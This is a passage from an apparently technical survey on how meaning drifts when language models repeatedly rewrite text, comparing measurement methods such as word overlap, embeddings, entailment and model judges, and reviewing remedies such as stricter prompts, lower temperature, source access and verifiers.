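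To test the hypothesis, researchers could give the same research reports to models, members of the public and professional science writers, and have each group produce chains of five rewrites. All of them would see the previous version while rewriting and follow the same instructions and word limit. Belem and colleagues propose human chains of this kind, with some writers told to preserve the meaning and others to preserve both meaning and certainty. Another group of people working from memory would show how much of the loss in older experiments was due to forgetting.

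Human annotators who did not know who had written each text would then calculate two figures after every hop:

retention = source claims still present / all source claims

strengthening = retained claims that became stronger / retained claims

The hypothesis predicts that both figures will be higher for models than for people. If skill matters more, the science writers should retain more claims than the public and strengthen fewer. The annotators would also need to compare strengthening only on claims that every group kept. Otherwise, people might appear careful simply because they dropped the hedged claims and kept the confident ones, which have little room to become stronger.

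## How drift is measured and what the checks miss

Comparing every claim with its source by hand is slow, so most researchers measure drift with software. They count shared words, compare embeddings, test for entailment, check claims one at a time or ask a model to judge. An invented sentence about a phone, with one altered version for each type of drift, helps show what each method misses.

| Version | Text |
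|---|---|
| Source | "The phone may survive brief submersion in fresh water but not in salt water." |
| Omission | "The phone may survive brief submersion in fresh water." |
| Exaggeration | "The phone will survive brief submersion in fresh water but not in salt water." |
| Misrepresentation | "The phone may survive brief submersion in salt water but not in fresh water." |
| Fabrication | "The phone may survive brief submersion in fresh water but not in salt water, and it floats." |
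| Faithful paraphrase | "This handset might withstand a short dip in fresh water, whereas one in salt water would ruin it." |

### Word overlap

Measures such as ROUGE count the words or short runs of words that two texts share. Dividing this count by the length of the rewrite shows how much of the rewrite comes from the source, and dividing it by the length of the source shows how much of the source remains.

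| Version | Rewrite's words found in the source | Source's words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 9 of 9 (100%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Exaggeration | 13 of 14 (93%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Misrepresentation | 14 of 14 (100%) | 14 of 14 (100%) |
| Fabrication | 14 of 17 (82%) | 14 of 14 (100%) |
| Faithful paraphrase | 6 of 18 (33%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |

Word overlap gives the worst scores to the only version with the right meaning, and perfect scores to the one whose advice would ruin a phone at the beach. Counting pairs of neighbouring words doesn't catch the error, because swapping "fresh" and "salt" leaves all 13 pairs in place. Word overlap is useful for checking a text that should be nearly a copy, but a rewrite is supposed to change the words.

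### Embedding similarity

Embeddings solve the problem with the paraphrase. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the two texts, a and b:

similarity = a · b / (|a| |b|).

"Handset" and "phone" have similar embeddings, so the paraphrase should score well, but so should the altered versions, since all of them are about a phone in water. A changed qualifier affects the score even less in a page of otherwise faithful text. Cosine similarity is also the same in both directions, so it can't show whether a rewrite lost or added something.

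Text length can also distort the score. In *Hallucination Detection in LLM-enriched Product Listings*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried using BERTScore to find unsupported material in product data. BERTScore matches each word to the most similar word in the other text. It flagged 48.5 per cent of short entries, such as colours and sizes, but only 0.3 per cent of long descriptions. They observed that it gave low scores to entries much shorter than the source and high scores to long text. Two TransTrace measures, IDR and MPE, are based on BERTScore and may share this weakness.

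### Entailment in both directions

Entailment depends on the order of the texts, so Cao and Dou tested it in both directions. If the source does not entail the rewrite, the rewrite has probably added something or made a claim stronger, and if the rewrite does not entail the source, it has probably lost something. Many entailment models also flag contradictions between the two texts.

| Version | Source entails rewrite? | Rewrite entails source? |
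|---|---|---|
| Omission | Yes | No |
| Exaggeration | No | Yes |
| Misrepresentation | No, contradicts it | No, contradicts it |
| Fabrication | No | Yes |
| Faithful paraphrase | Yes | Yes |

Exaggeration and fabrication produce the same entailment results, so even a perfect entailment model could not distinguish an exaggeration such as "will survive" from a fabrication such as "it floats". When a rewrite drops one claim and invents another, neither the source nor the rewrite entails the other. This is the same result a misrepresentation gives, even if the rewrite doesn't contradict the source.

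The test result depends on how a change affects the claim, which isn't always obvious from the wording. Omitting "brief" strengthens the claim to cover submersion of any length, so the source no longer entails the rewrite. Omitting the words about salt water leaves a weaker text that the source still entails. A check from source to rewrite will therefore find many lost qualifiers but miss a lost warning.

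Checking entailment in only one direction can mislead. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o edit human-written summaries in seven ways that should not have affected their accuracy. To confirm this, they used an entailment model to check each sentence of the edited summary against the original summary, and counted contradictions. For summaries of science fiction stories, the versions GPT-4o had made more concise had the lowest contradiction rate of all, at 1.8 per cent.

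One of these concise versions is just over a third as long as the original. The original describes a prison where women sit on rotten grass mats, and contrasts them with enslaved men who work in the open air. The concise version mentions neither the mats nor the contrast, although the prompt told GPT-4o not to omit any information. A shorter text has fewer chances to contradict the original, so the check favours the edits that lose the most. Testing whether the concise version entailed the original would have exposed the losses.

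### Scores that move when the meaning should not

That study mainly tested six automatic measures of how consistent a summary is with its source. A reliable measure should give nearly the same score before and after a harmless edit. The test covered 711 summaries of stories, European human rights judgments and computer science papers.

The sources were too long for most of the measures to process whole. For each summary sentence, a program used embeddings to find the most similar source sentences and added some of their neighbours to form passages. The measure scored the summary sentence against each passage, and the program kept the highest score, then averaged these scores over the whole summary. A sentence that combines facts from distant parts of a judgment may get a low score because no single passage supports all of it.

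These are the average scores for the legal summaries, on scales that are not comparable between measures.

| Measure | Original | Paraphrased | Made concise | Reworded with negations | Unrelated source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
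| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore from 0.52 to 0.38, so anyone comparing two summarisers by this measure could mistake a difference in style for a difference in accuracy. Five of the six measures rose when GPT-4o inserted an irrelevant sentence from the source, probably because a copied sentence is easy to support from the source and raises the average.

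The same summary can score differently depending on how much of the source it is compared with. On the legal summaries, AlignScore averaged 0.36 when the program compared each summary sentence with single source sentences, and 0.64 when it included two neighbours on either side.

The large drops for negation may be correct responses to changed meaning. Mujahid and colleagues count them as failures because they told GPT-4o to add negations that left the meaning intact. But in the example they print, a statement that the choice of neural network depends mainly on the nature of the physical problem became a statement that it does not, so the score should fall. On the computer science summaries, which include this example, UniEval fell from 0.73 to 0.32, while AlignScore only fell from 0.21 to 0.20. AlignScore's stability may be the worse result. Mujahid and colleagues acknowledge that, without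 human annotation, they cannot be certain that every edit preserved the facts.

### Claim-by-claim checking and Google's AI Overviews

Checking a text one claim at a time, as FActScore did for the translation chains, shows where an error is and gives an understandable result, such as "one claim in nine". In the phone example, this check would flag "it floats" as an unsupported claim but miss the omission. Finding the omission would require splitting the source into claims and looking for each one in the rewrite.

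The best-known recent figure of this kind concerns AI Overviews, the generated answers that Google places above its search results. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported in November that one claim in nine had no support in the pages that Google cited. The figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers entered 55,393 trending searches and received 7,583 overviews. The model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning split these into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages.

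| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% |

The last three labels make up the 11.0 per cent reported in the news. Xu and colleagues call omission the dominant failure, but they use "omission" for claims in the overviews that are missing from the cited pages. In a rewrite, such claims would be fabrications. The study did not measure what the overviews left out.

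Some of the claims labelled "vague", which count as consistent, may be exaggerations. One overview gave an end time for the 2026 Oscars, but the cited pages gave that time only for the 2025 ceremony, along with the show's usual length, so the overview presented a reasonable guess as fact. Counting all the vague claims as drift would raise the total from 11.0 to 15.4 per cent, although some of them are surely harmless.

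Other features of the method could push the figure either way:

- **Unread pages.** The program did not read social media pages, although YouTube, Facebook and Instagram were among the five most frequently cited sites. A claim that only a video supported would count as unsupported.
- **Unchecked facts.** In a sample of 100 overviews, the model failed to extract about 17 per cent of the facts. If none of the missed facts lacked support, the true share would be about 9.2 per cent. If they lacked support twice as often as the others, it would be about 12.9 per cent.
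- **Lenient labels.** Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 sampled labels, including 19 of the 20 marked "clear". One error in 20 is a small problem in the sample, but the same rate across all the clear claims would affect more than 4,000, though some might only move to "vague".

The result is good evidence that cited sources do not always support the claims attached to them. But half of the searches were about sport, and all came from one location in the United States, so one in nine is not a general error rate for AI Overviews or for summaries.

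### Checks on product listings and advertisements

Shops need checks they can afford to run on millions of products. Jiang and colleagues, who worked at Amazon, proposed a two-phase check. First, simple measures compared each generated entry with the original listing and flagged those without support. Then Claude 2, a model from 2023, examined only the flagged entries. For one item, the brand name "Lilly Pulitzer" passed because it appeared in the source. The size "12inchx10inch" was flagged because the source gave no dimensions, and Claude 2 confirmed that the generating model had invented it.

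Matching exact words worked well for short entries with definite values, exceeding the company's targets for both precision (the share of flagged entries that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong entries that it flagged). On longer descriptions, recall also exceeded the target, but no first-phase method reached 30 per cent of the precision target, and Claude's review barely improved the combined score. Jiang and colleagues do not disclose the targets, so the true error rates are unknown.

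The check has categories for text that contradicts the source or lacks support in it, but none for exaggeration. An exact match could flag "brilliant" in a description of a blue bag, but it would also flag harmless synonyms. Human annotators used common sense and accepted "walking" as a recommended use for a sandal, while the automatic check rejected it because the source didn't mention walking. Jiang and colleagues also mention the danger of failing to generate a warning that a toy is a choking hazard, but their method examines only generated entries, so it would not detect a missing one.

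A later system for search advertisements does treat exaggeration as a fault, at least when people review the results. Liu, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, describe how it works:

1. The system takes a search term and retrieves the titles and descriptions of matching products from the shop.
2. Claude Haiku uses them to write headlines and descriptions.
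3. A second request shortens the results, because headlines must have fewer than 30 characters.

The third step creates a short rewriting chain. Its printed prompt contains the earlier text, the search term and the instructions, but no product data.

Human reviewers examined 150,000 of these advertisements and rejected 2.79 per cent. "Over claim", meaning praise beyond what is reasonable or substantiated, accounted for 13.92 per cent of the rejections, or about 580 advertisements. The automatic check used rules to look for unsafe content, mentions of sales and a lack of variety, while a model judge scored relevance and generality from 0 to 5. Exaggeration is not one of these five criteria. Liu and colleagues say that the judge prevents overclaims, and its prompt has a space for reasons to reject an advertisement, but they don't report how many of the 580 it caught.

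The automatic check agreed with the reviewers in a reported 89.57 per cent of cases. A check that approved every advertisement would have agreed with them in 97.21 per cent. The automatic check rejected many advertisements that the reviewers had accepted, and still approved 55 per cent of those they had rejected.

The human verdicts were also unreliable. When Liu and colleagues rechecked a sample, 29 per cent of the rejections and 3 per cent of the acceptances were mistakes. Reviewers accepted far more advertisements than they rejected, so if the sample is representative, they missed more bad ones (about 2.9 per cent of all advertisements) than they caught (about 2.0 per cent).

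The listing check can therefore catch wrong attributes, provided that the attributes are short and definite. Neither system has shown that it catches exaggeration.

### Model judges and the words around a claim

A model judge can in principle detect every type of drift, since its prompt can cover losses, additions and changes of strength. In practice, what it detects depends largely on the prompt. The ten-point drift scale in the advertising experiment combined several questions in one score, while Belem and colleagues asked only which of two texts was more certain. The table compares a judge's weaknesses with those of the other measures.

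| Measure | Drift it tends to miss |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | Exaggeration by a single word; misrepresentation that rearranges the same words |
| Embedding similarity | Any small change, especially in a long text |
| Entailment from source to rewrite | Omission of a whole claim |
| Entailment from rewrite to source | Exaggeration and fabrication |
| Checking each claim in the rewrite | Omission; exaggeration if the checker is lenient |
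| Model judge | Exaggeration, if the prompt doesn't define what counts as the same meaning |

Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, tested the last of these weaknesses by planting one known change in each of 80 short passages. Forty changes altered possibility or necessity, such as "may" becoming "will". Another 29 altered frequency or quantity, such as "some streams" becoming "all streams", and 11 made a number more precise. One passage changed a mineral's water content from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent would fit only the original.

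Each judge saw every change under three conditions:

- **Bare edit:** the original passage with only the planted change.
- **Rewrite:** the altered sentence word for word, with the rest of the passage reworded by Gemma 4 31B.
- **Checklist:** the same rewrite, with extra instructions for the judge.

With the basic prompt, the judge had to decide whether each text preserved the meaning of the source. With the checklist, the judge had to examine every factual statement, qualification, negation, frequency, scope, causal claim and distinction between possibility and necessity. It also had to treat a text as unacceptable if it changed the certainty of a claim, even if the gist was the same.

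All of the altered passages should have failed. The table shows how many the judges approved, out of the usable answers.

| Judge | Bare edit | Rewrite | Rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 (45%) | 61 of 77 (79%) | 19 of 80 (24%) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 (23%) | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 (16%) | 60 of 77 (78%) | 1 of 78 (1%) |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 (1%) | 27 of 78 (35%) | 0 of 78 |

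On passages with a usable answer in both conditions, rewording the surrounding text raised false approvals by 60.0 percentage points for DeepSeek, 35.1 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 23.3 for GLM. No judge approved a bare edit but rejected its rewrite. The checklist lowered false approvals by 76.0 points for DeepSeek, 54.5 for Gemma, 34.2 for Qwen and 24.0 for GLM.

One explanation is that a single changed word stands out when everything else is identical, but not when every sentence is different. That explanation is incomplete, because the judges sometimes noticed the change and approved it anyway. One edit replaced "often" with "always" in the claim that we often mistake familiarity for understanding. DeepSeek rejected the text when this was the only change. It approved a full rewrite containing the same change, which it called minor, but rejected that rewrite when it had the checklist. The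 checklist may therefore work partly by setting a stricter standard, and not only by directing attention to small words.

In every request, the judge also saw a version with only a new heading, which it should have accepted, and a version that denied the source, which it should have rejected. The judges rejected every denial and accepted 909 of 924 headings. With the checklist, however, GLM rejected 8 of 77 passages that differed only in their heading. A judge that rejected every substantial rewrite would still have judged both versions correctly. A thorough but faithful paraphrase would have been a harder test of whether the checklist makes judges too strict, but the experiment did not include one.

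Kaliutau states this limit and several others. In a review of 24 rewrites, 20 seemed to contain a change in meaning besides the planted one. One rewrite followed "always" with an explicit exception. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole rewrite, not of style alone. The extra changes gave the judges more reasons to reject these passages, which makes the false approvals more striking. But when the judges used the checklist, they may have rejected some passages for the extra changes rather than the planted one.

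The experiment used one rewriting model, one family of prompts and one answer from each judge per passage and condition. Of the 960 planned answers, 36 were missing or unusable, and only three of the eight comparisons met all of Kaliutau's preset standards for completeness and controls. Still, every result would have kept the same direction whatever the missing or unusable answers had been. Because the changes were planted, the rates show how judges handle a known problem, not how often such errors pass in ordinary editing.

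Wording can also affect models that check a claim against evidence instead of an earlier text. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had 11 models compare scientific claims with tables and figures. After another model rewrote the claims in a cautious tone, all 11 accepted claims that the evidence refuted more often, by 2.4 to 9.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy changed little, and some of the shift is reasonable because a hedged claim is harder to refute. But one model accepted a true claim about bacteria in none of ten attempts with the original wording, and in nine of ten after the rewrite added "suggested" and changed some other words.

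### How far people agree that the meaning is the same

Researchers usually validate these measures against human judgement, so disagreement between people limits how good any measure can appear. Wu and colleagues asked four language researchers whether rewrites had kept the meaning of the original scientific claims. The annotators gave 391 verdicts on 282 claims, and 81.8 per cent of the verdicts were that the meaning was the same. The share was 90.0 per cent when the rewrite added one decorative word, such as "noteworthy", and 74.5 per cent when it was meant to impress reviewers.

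Two people judged 109 of the claims and agreed on 78.9 per cent of them. Whether that is good depends on how much agreement to expect by chance. About 83 per cent of these verdicts were "same meaning". Two people who gave that answer at random 83 per cent of the time would agree on 0.83² + 0.17², or about 71.8 per cent. Kappa uses this estimate:

κ = (0.789 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) = 0.25.

Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.83 × 0.17, or about 28.2 per cent, to avoid penalising annotators when one answer is much more common:

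AC1 = (0.789 − 0.282) / (1 − 0.282) = 0.71.

One figure looks poor and the other substantial, although both describe the same verdicts. The individual annotators' rates are easier to interpret. One annotator found a change of meaning in only 4.7 per cent of cases and another in 32.7 per cent. They judged different sets of claims, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. They probably had different standards for what counts as a change of meaning.

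A model judge that matched one of these annotators 79 per cent of the time would do about as well as a second expert. A program that always answered "same meaning" would do slightly better, at about 83 per cent. Raw agreement is therefore a poor way to validate a judge on ordinary rewrites, most of which people consider faithful. Testing a judge on planted changes avoids this problem because the right answer is fixed in advance, but someone has to decide which changes count, and in Kaliutau's experiment a single annotator made that decision.

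Written rules can reduce disagreement, but different rules can give opposite answers. The guidelines from Wu and colleagues amount to a two-way entailment test, in which a rewrite changes a claim's meaning if any possible evidence would support one version but not the other. By this test, changing "20% better" to "approximately 20% better" alters the meaning, but the guidelines treat changing "consistently outperforms" to "arguably outperforms" as only a shift in tone. Both rewrites would fail Kaliutau's checklist, the second because "arguably" makes the claim less certain.

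## What reduces drift

The easiest way to reduce drift is to tell the model not to change the meaning. Methods that take more work include using a different model, giving every writer the source, checking each draft and retraining the model. Researchers have tested some of these on ordinary rewriting, but the evidence for others comes from related tasks, and a few are still only proposals.

### Instructions to preserve meaning

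Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to their prompts for rewriting scientific findings: to preserve the meaning of the text, not to hallucinate, and to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average share of rewrites that changed the certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news versions, which removed most of the difference between the two.

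The last instruction, which was about certainty, did the most to stop claims from becoming stronger. With the original prompt, 26.7 per cent of the paraphrases were more certain than the source. The first two additions lowered this to 25.8 and then 24.6 per cent, and the last lowered it to 19.4 per cent. With the last instruction included, 20.7 per cent were less certain than the source, so increases and decreases were almost equally common.

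That balance doesn't make any single rewrite faithful. If rewriting raises the certainty of a claim in one radiology report by 0.3 and lowers it in another by 0.3, the average change is zero, but the readers of both get the wrong impression. Belem and colleagues conclude that instructions rebalance errors instead of preventing them. This is a little harsh, since the total also fell by 10.5 percentage points for paraphrases and 22.4 for news.

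The remaining 40 per cent may also overstate the problem. An early version of the judge found a difference in 13 of 100 sentence pairs that were meant to express the same certainty. Most of the changes were slight. Even without the extra instructions, only 4.3 to 15.6 per cent of the news versions differed clearly from the source, depending on the model.

The original prompt's instruction to avoid copying phrases from the text may have worked against the additions. A model rewriting "may be associated with" had to find other words of exactly the same strength. The prompt for paraphrasing radiology sentences had no such rule, and most models changed the certainty of those sentences less often, though the subject matter also differed. Letting models copy hedges might help more than adding another warning, but Belem and colleagues did not test this.

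Stricter instructions also helped in translation chains. Mohamed and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate 30 news articles repeatedly with three prompts. The simplest only asked for a translation. The standard prompt also asked the model to preserve all the meaning, and the strictest told it not to add, omit or modify any detail. Stricter prompts preserved more of the facts and the wording. But in the main experiments, the lorry driver's fine turned into compensation even though the standard prompt asked the model to preserve the meaning.

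Removing an instruction to be accurate increases drift. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a repeat of an earlier telephone experiment, in which 15 agents passed on a message in their own words. Embedding similarity to the first message fell significantly faster without the original instruction to be accurate. Results from different chains are therefore hard to compare unless their prompts include similar instructions about accuracy.

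### Lower temperature

Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses when it chooses each word. If the model gives word i a score of zᵢ, the probability of choosing that word at temperature T is

P(word i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T),

where the sum runs over all possible words. Lowering T makes the most probable word even more likely. Greedy decoding, which corresponds to a temperature of zero, always chooses it.

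Mohamed and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate 30 news articles into French and back 100 times at each of five temperatures, from almost zero to 1. At the lowest temperature, FActScore, their measure of factual agreement with the original, dropped slightly in the first two round trips and then stayed stable. At a temperature of 1, it fell fastest and kept falling.

One article reported that the European football body UEFA fined the English and Irish football associations after fans booed the national anthems before a match. After 100 round trips at the lowest temperature, the anthems were still "booed". At 0.5 they were "insulted", and at 0.75 they were "deemed offensive", which implies that the anthems caused the offence rather than the fans. At 1, only "incidents" before the match remained in the text.

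Belem and colleagues found the opposite effect on certainty when they compared greedy decoding with a temperature of 1 for single paraphrases and news versions of scientific findings. Greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9 to 20 per cent, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes made claims more certain.

The findings don't directly conflict, because one concerns facts after many translations and the other concerns certainty after one rewrite. A fact-checker might also accept "reduces" where the source has "may reduce", so a chain of translations could look factually stable while its claims became too strong.

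Lower temperature could reduce some kinds of drift and increase others, because it makes the model choose its most likely words more often. Unlikely words can introduce errors that build up over a chain of rewrites, and lower temperature makes them rarer. But when the most likely word changes the meaning, lower temperature makes that change more frequent. Suppose that, when rewriting a tentative finding, a model gives "shows" a probability of 0.6 and "suggests" a probability of 0.4. It strengthens the claim 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 69 per cent at 0.5, and every time with greedy decoding. If "suggests" were the more likely word, lower temperature would help preserve the hedge.

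Measuring both facts and certainty in the same chains at several temperatures would test this explanation. Until then, a low temperature is a reasonable choice for preserving names and events, but it does not replace checking hedges. It also makes repeated rewrites less varied.

### Larger models

Belem and colleagues also compared smaller and larger models from three companies on the two tasks with the most distortion in each subject. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty.

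| Model | Findings rewritten as news | Radiology sentences paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 39.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1 | 19.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 29.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8 | 27.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5 | 18.6 |

Larger Claude models did better on news but not much better on radiology. GPT-5.4 mini did best on both tasks. It was also the judge and might have favoured its own writing, but a separate classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order. The larger Claude and Gemini models also had later version numbers, so their results cannot isolate the effect of size.

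When GPT models rewrote news, model size seems to have affected the direction of the changes more than their number. GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 23.2 per cent of the findings and weakened 21.1 per cent. The full GPT-5.4 strengthened 15.1 per cent and weakened 31.0 per cent. Someone who looked only for exaggeration would see an improvement, although the larger model changed slightly more findings overall.

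*When Less is More* (2026) found that larger models were often less faithful than smaller ones, but the task was very different. A model called a compressor turned each passage of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) into 64, 16 or 4 lists of numbers, and a second model tried to reconstruct the passage word for word from those lists. The compressors ranged from 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters.

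The researchers tested the reconstructions with questions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. Each passage had 20 questions: 15 with an answer in the exact words of the source and 5 with no answer in it. The questions covered seven dimensions of semantic drift. The table compares two Qwen3 compressors on web passages, using 64 lists per passage.

| Dimension | What the question checks | 4 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
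|---|---|---|---|
| Main topic | The central subject | 86% | 61% |
| Entity list | Every item in a list | 90% | 66% |
| Predicate exactness | The exact verb or relation | 93% | 62% |
| Relation anchor | Links such as cause or contrast | 81% | 54% |
| Coreference | What a word such as "it" refers to | 83% | 54% |
| Role binding | Who did what to whom | 87% | 66% |
| Modifier scope | Qualifiers and limits | 90% | 61% |

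The larger compressor had fewer correct answers on every dimension. Among the Llama models, average accuracy across two sets of passages also fell, from 82 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter version to 64 per cent for the 90-billion one. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters generally did well, and the smallest model was not always the best.

A separate test used passages that contradicted common knowledge, such as one that placed Einstein's birth in France. The largest compressors were more likely to replace the unusual claim with the familiar fact. This error is a particular risk when a model summarises a surprising result.

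The Qwen compressor with 32 billion parameters scored 0.97 out of 1 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, so its reconstructions of web text were nearly identical to the source. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that about 40 per cent of the answers about web passages were wrong. The choice of passages may explain part of the gap, because the researchers discarded those that all five Qwen compressors handled well. They also used the same learning rate for every model size, and the largest models may have needed different training.

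The experiment is therefore weak evidence against using a large model for ordinary rewriting, where the model can read the whole text and doesn't have to reproduce it exactly. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, strong models were the ones that passed on content without a telephone effect. Neither result makes size alone a reliable way to choose a model, and larger models usually cost more to run.

### The source at every hop

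If every writer receives the source as well as the previous version, a later writer can restore a claim that an earlier one dropped. The data processing inequality then no longer limits the chain.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) presents a mathematical model of agents that relay a vote. In this model, the signal shrinks at every hop, as in the equal-risk model, and extra steps help only if they bring in new evidence, for example by retrieving a document or verifying a claim.

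The closest experimental evidence comes from *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026). Three agents in turn judged the same official evidence, and each later agent also saw the previous one's judgement and reason. Comments shown only to the first agent shifted its judgement by 0.171, the second agent's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, a fall of 54 per cent from first to third. When every agent saw the comments, the later agents' judgements shifted by 0.032 more on average.

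This suggests that access to the original evidence can weaken an earlier influence without removing it. But the agents were making judgements rather than rewriting a text, and every agent had the official evidence. A direct test would run the same rewriting chain with and without the source at each step, then count how many lost claims return.

The main drawback of giving every model the original source is the extra reading. With a 10,000-word source and five rewrites, the models have to read 50,000 words of source material instead of 10,000. A long input can also make a model overlook details, and a company may not want every model to see a confidential report.

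Letting a writer ask about a particular point takes less work. *AgentAsk* (2025) argues that a request to verify a specific value at the handoff can keep an error from spreading. In the migraine example, the model writing the advertisement could send back a question about whether the trial had proved that the device worked. This depends on the model detecting that something is missing, which is difficult when the text it receives already sounds certain.

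Another option is to keep the most important claims word for word throughout the chain. An editor marks passages that no model may change, such as "may have cut headache days" and "40 adults who had chronic migraine", and software checks that they are still there. The paraphrasing rules in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) similarly require protected technical content to match exactly and every version to be compared with its own original.

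Exact matching is reliable and takes little compute, but it protects only what someone has marked. It can also make the text stiff. And it doesn't check the surrounding text, so a sentence that keeps "may have" can still appear under the heading "Proven relief".

### Attaching origin and support to each claim

Cao and Dou tested a more elaborate structure in November 2026. Each agent received a record instead of plain text, containing the claim, its support status, its source, the evidence for it and its transmission history. The agent returned the claim and these details in a fixed format, and no new evidence entered the chain.

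Cao and Dou ran the single-model chains and the five-model chain with plain text and again with the record, giving four conditions. They gave each output one of five labels, checking first for contradiction and then for entailment in both directions. The table shows the percentage of texts with each label after five hops.

| Label | Meaning | One model, plain text | One model, record | Five models, plain text | Five models, record |
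|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Each text entails the other | 62.7 | 97.0 | 31.3 | 95.7 |
| Expanded | Keeps the claim and adds to it | 14.7 | 0.5 | 28.9 | 0.7 |
| Contracted | Keeps only part of the claim | 3.9 | 0.04 | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| Contradicted | Conflicts with the claim | 11.4 | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.1 |
| Drifted or lost | Neither keeps nor contradicts the claim | 7.4 | 1.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 |

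These are the largest improvements of any remedy tested on a chain of rewrites, but they may come mostly from copying. In the chain of five models, every text was equivalent to the original for the first three hops, and the average embedding distance from it was 0.000. Rephrasing the claims would almost certainly have produced some measurable distance. The record had a field for the claim, and the easiest way to fill it was to repeat the text.

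Copying is a good way to pass on a single sentence, but it would not work for a report that each agent has to shorten. The experiment also changed several things at once, since the record added information and replaced free text with a fixed format. Giving some chains the same format with only the claim would show whether the source, evidence and support status made a difference.

Mistral 7B, the fourth model in the mixed chain, kept all the details in the record correct in only 64.6 per cent of its outputs, although 95.8 per cent of its claims were still equivalent to the original. The next model scored 99.9 per cent, but this measured only whether it repeated the details it received, so a record can pass a check at the last hop after losing something earlier.

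A record mainly helps by letting a later writer or reader see that a claim lacks support and decide whether to use it. Even a perfect record doesn't make an unsupported claim true. Keeping one also makes the prompt longer at every hop and adds work to handle replies in the wrong format.

### Checking and choosing drafts

A verifier is a program or model that compares a draft with its source. It can reject a draft that changes the meaning, send it back with corrections, or score several drafts so the system keeps the best one. A model used as a verifier needs precise instructions, since the judges in Kaliutau's experiment approved far fewer altered texts when they had a checklist.

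*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tested repeated correction of text that a model had written from a complete set of facts. A verifier listed the claims that contradicted the facts and the facts the text omitted, and the model revised its text over a few rounds. For GPT-5.4 mini, this raised precision, the share of claims that agreed with the facts, from 0.640 to 0.881.

Precision can also rise because a model says less, so a verifier that checks only the claims in a draft favors drafts that leave facts out. Telling the model which facts are missing counters this, but it requires a list of everything the text should include. Such a list is easier to make for a product's specifications than for an essay.

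Each correction is another rewrite and can introduce new errors. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a method that limits this risk by editing a claim in a summary only if the evidence against it passes a threshold, and leaving the rest of the summary unchanged. The same rule is sensible for a chain of rewrites, because rewriting a sentence that is already faithful can't make it more so.

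Reranking avoids the extra rewrite by generating several drafts and keeping the one with the best score. Suppose that each draft has a 40 per cent chance of changing a claim's certainty, and that the drafts are independent. The chance that all four of a set of four are wrong is

0.4⁴ = 0.026, or 2.6 per cent.

A perfect verifier would therefore almost always find a faithful draft among the four. But extra drafts don't help if the model distorts the same 40 per cent of claims every time. They also don't help with greedy decoding, which normally produces the same draft each time. Writing four drafts takes about four times as much computation as writing one, and checking them adds more work.

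*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025) compared several ways to improve summaries. Changing the prompt made little difference. When a model revised its own summary, coverage of the source improved slightly but faithfulness fell. Reranking clearly did better than these methods, and combining it with preference training gave the best results, with gains of about 12 per cent in coverage and 8 per cent in faithfulness. The scores did not measure certainty separately, so it is unclear whether the summaries kept the source's hedges.

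Belem and colleagues propose using a verifier to reject or rerank drafts that change a claim's certainty, but they have not tested it. They also suggest showing the model examples of rewrites that preserve certainty. Because their judge agreed only moderately with people, a verifier based on it would sometimes reject good drafts and pass bad ones.

### Training models to preserve claims

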